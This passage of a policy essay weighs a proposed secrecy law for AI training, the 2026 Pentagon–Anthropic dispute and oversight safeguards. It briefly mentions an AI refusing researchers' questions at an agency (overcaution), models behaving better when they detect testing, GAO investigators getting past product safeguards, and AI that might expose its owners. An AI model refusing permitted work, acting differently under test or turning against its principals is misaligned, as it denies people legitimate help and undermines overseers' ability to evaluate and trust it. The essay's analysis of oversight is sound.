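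Narrowing the clause would not stop officials from keeping the government's instructions secret. The government produces those instructions, so officials can classify them under ordinary rules, whatever Congress says about training methods.

### What outsiders could still check

Defenders of a narrow law can reply that a developer can publish its aims while keeping its methods secret, much as people debated the morality of the hydrogen bomb without knowing its design. Outsiders already criticize value documents without needing technical details such as the reward model. For example, Zvi would like Anthropic to promise to consult Amanda Askell, the philosopher who led the writing of the constitution, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to say so publicly if it overrides either of them.

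There was little doubt that a working hydrogen bomb would destroy a city, whereas it is uncertain whether a model will follow its value document. Much of the evidence on that question is in the training materials. Published aims let people argue about what a model should do, but they do not show whether the developer succeeded or how hard it tried.

Users can learn some things about a model's values and safeguards by observing its behavior. The GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four commercial products without seeing any secrets. Millions of users would soon notice if a popular chatbot refused to criticize one political party. They would be much less likely to notice behavior that appears once in a million conversations, or a model that behaves better when it can tell that somebody is testing it. They also can't observe models they don't have access to, such as internal models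 and those built for classified work.

Companies already withhold much of this material, including most reward models and full sets of training data, so a born-secret law would take little of it from outsiders.

A born-secret law would make secrecy about how AI models are trained harder to undo. Today a company can decide to disclose what it has kept secret, a competitor can choose to be more open, an academic can work out a similar method and publish it, and a court can order a company to produce its records. Under the law, the company, the competitor and the academic would need an agency's permission, and the government would have a reason to resist the court order. An employee who described how her company trains its model might risk prison as well as her job.

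Even the narrow clause would immediately restrict outside research on models' internal calculations, which mostly uses open-weight models. If the developers of these models crossed the threshold, they could no longer publish the weights. Independent researchers could keep studying older and weaker models, but they would gradually know less about the models that mattered most. The threshold would therefore affect outside scrutiny at least as much as the list of exemptions would.

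### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, people without clearances joined a debate about values in the classified use of AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", even in its most sensitive military and intelligence applications, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

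The fullest account of the quarrel is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. By January 2026 that policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always prohibited the two disputed uses, but only by contract. Anthropic could not enforce the limits technically, read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter a model once the Pentagon had it.

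In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all the limits. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, agreed to drop most of them and defended the other two by email. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first reason is mainly technical and the second is mainly about values, though deciding how reliable a weapon must be before it may kill without a person's approval is also a moral question. On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that the company's competitors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

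Both sides also argued in public. In January Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring every Pentagon AI contract to allow any lawful use. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed those limits with *The New York Times*. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company.

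Many others joined the dispute after Anthropic sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists. They could all read the two disputed limits because nobody had made them secret.

Under the broad clause, they probably could not have read them. The limits concern the utilization of a frontier model, so Amodei's essay might have disclosed restricted data, and the court might have heard much of the evidence in closed session, as Judge Warren did in 1979. The narrow clause exempts terms of use, so it would not have restricted the argument.

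Even so, the public was arguing with very little information. Ordinary classification was enough to keep outsiders from knowing how the Pentagon was using Claude or whether it planned either of the disputed uses, and Anthropic could not see for itself.

The Pentagon had a good reason to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it. The California judge agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch, but Thayer's argument does not explain the wider punishment. The judge found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them, and pointed out that on March 4, after Hegseth had formally found a security risk, a senior Pentagon official was still trying to reach a deal with the company and wrote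 that they were "very close".

The appeals court in Washington took a different view in Anthropic's other case, which involved a different statute. On September 25 it voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this statute covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. On the majority's reading, ordinary training and safety guardrails can count as manipulation if they might disrupt a government function, even if the developer means no harm and cannot touch the model after delivery.

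The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that nothing in the record showed it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

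The appeals court's ruling, which concerns what the Pentagon may refuse to buy, treats a developer's choices about what a model should refuse as a possible security risk. The ruling makes nothing secret, but if Congress were writing a secrecy law, officials could use the same reasoning to argue that the law should cover those choices. The ruling may not last, because in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, though Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on November 18.

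### Decisions by people with clearances

People with clearances might not know what they were deciding, although the last step of the argument depends on their knowing. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes the government's use of AI for national security as a "double black box". In *The Double Black Box*, a podcast about her book (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), the outer box is the traditional secrecy around national security. The inner box is the AI itself, since even experts often cannot explain how a model reached its answer.

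In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) describes how the two problems combine. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not learn that officials used AI to write an important intelligence report, or why an autonomous weapon failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

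Deeks writes about the government's own systems, but a born-secret law would extend the outer box to commercial models and university research. It would probably also make the inner box harder to open, because many of the people trying to understand how models work are academics and company researchers who publish their results. A small group with clearances could choose a model's values in secret and still not know which values the model had learned.

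Deeks hopes that technology companies, foreign allies and state governments can sometimes check the executive branch. Patel doubted that AI companies could, because they had lobbied so hard for the government to adopt their products. Anthropic's refusal a few months later counts against Patel's prediction, but the prediction held for most of the industry if Hegseth was right about Anthropic's competitors.

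Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries about an even smaller group. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he considers how a company might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as good as the best people at every mental task. He guesses that companies now wait three to nine months to announce a new capability, and he expects them to hide AGI for longer. A few dozen employees would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy. Company leaders and a few executive branch officials would decide which of the employees' concerns to take seriously.

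This group would face the most important questions about AI values. Kokotajlo asks whether the system should always be honest, whether it should expose its owners if they seemed to have become corrupt, and which side it should take if the company and the government disagreed. He fears the group would probably misjudge whether the system shared the group's goals. If the group judged correctly, its members would have enormous power over everyone else.

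In his scenario, a company could keep the project secret by itself, but a born-secret law would make the secrecy much harder to break. He already expects a president who was part of the project to regard a whistleblower as a traitor, and the law would give prosecutors grounds to charge the whistleblower.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race to build AGI more dangerous. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals would race as fast as they could anyway, and Chinese spies would discover what was happening even if the American public did not. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which officials kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That is close to the truth, although a few congressional leaders did know.

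His argument works less well for other American companies. They are unlikely to spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so they could learn something from a published result. Companies have also been more open so far than he feared. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos before most of its customers could use it. But a company has commercial reasons to announce a product, and these may not apply to a system it wants only for its own research.

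Kokotajlo admits he is not confident about any of this. His proposal is similar in spirit to the narrow clause. Companies would keep their weights secret but tell the public what their best internal systems can do. They would also publish a "safety case", a document explaining why they think those systems do not endanger people.

### Safeguards

If Congress passed a born-secret law for AI, the most useful protection would be a list of exempt categories, which would have to be part of the law's definition of secret information. The 1946 Act directed the Commission to encourage the spread of scientific information, but that instruction was outside the definition of Restricted Data and did little for anyone whose work the definition covered.

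An exemption would also need a rule for documents that mix exempt and restricted information. A report on a model's dishonest behavior, for example, may have to mention how the developer trained it. Congress could let the author publish unless an official identified particular passages and explained the danger to a judge. Readers could infer that a marked passage matters, but a sentence about training data is seldom as revealing as the word "implosion" was in 1946, and hiding the entire report would do the public much more harm.

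Expiry dates suit AI secrets better than nuclear ones, because training methods go out of date quickly. Congress could limit secrecy to two years unless a named official renewed it and gave reasons. This would help historians and later researchers, but it might come too late for the people affected by a decision. If such a limit had applied to the advisers' report on the hydrogen bomb, the public could have read it in late 1951. That was 21 months after Truman decided to go ahead, but a year before the first full test, so a debate about a test ban might still have been useful. Congress would also need to cap renewals, or secrets would accumulate as invention secrecy orders have.

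Deeks's most developed safeguard is wider access for Congress. She proposes a statute that would restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security, require reports on them, keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and create a Joint Committee on AI. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) describes a lecture in which Deeks suggested that the president should have to sign off on high-risk uses, as with covert action. This requirement would at least make one elected official answerable for those uses.

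Patel sees practical difficulties, because a covert action is a distinct event that officials can report, while an AI system may run in the background all day and influence thousands of decisions. It is unclear which of these decisions Congress should hear about, or whether its members and staff could evaluate the reports. Deeks herself acknowledges that legislators may not be very interested, because both parties regard AI as essential to competition with China.

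Members of a new joint committee on AI, like those of the nuclear one, could not explain their conclusions on secret matters to voters. Letting every member of Congress read the documents would not change that. Since 1976, a Senate procedure has let the intelligence committee seek to release classified information over a president's objection, but senators have hardly ever used it. A law on AI could make disclosure easier by allowing any committee with access to publish a conclusion about a model's behavior if it left out the technical details.

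Congress could also require the agency to publish its interpretations of the law. Patel cites a precedent involving the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress required the government to review that court's most significant opinions for possible release. The published versions usually have parts blacked out, but they have helped the public understand some surveillance programs much better. Publishing the agency's interpretations would similarly help an interpretability researcher judge whether her next paper was legal.

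Kokotajlo would let at least ten thousand outside researchers (an arbitrary number) test the models that companies use internally. They would work on the company's servers under heavy monitoring, without receiving the weights. He would also let employees criticize the safety case without asking permission. Some of the researchers would certainly talk, but under the narrow clause they could lawfully discuss what they found. This would solve much of the problem of internal models that no user can observe.

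None of this would apply to the models the government uses for classified work. Outsiders would need an independent reviewer for those. Deeks suggests an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency whose members can see classified programs. Patel supports the idea but thinks the existing board would need a much broader mission and far more resources. The existing board is also easy to disable. President Trump left it without a quorum in January 2025 by removing its three Democratic members.

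The Government Accountability Office may be a better place for the reviewer, because it answers to Congress and has already tested commercial models. The reviewer would need cleared staff, access to the models and the right to publish a short verdict on each one. For Claude Gov, the reviewer could report how the model's behavior differs from the published constitution, and whether and how reliably it will help with the two uses that Anthropic tried to prohibit. It could publish this without revealing how Anthropic trained the model or what the Pentagon was using it for.
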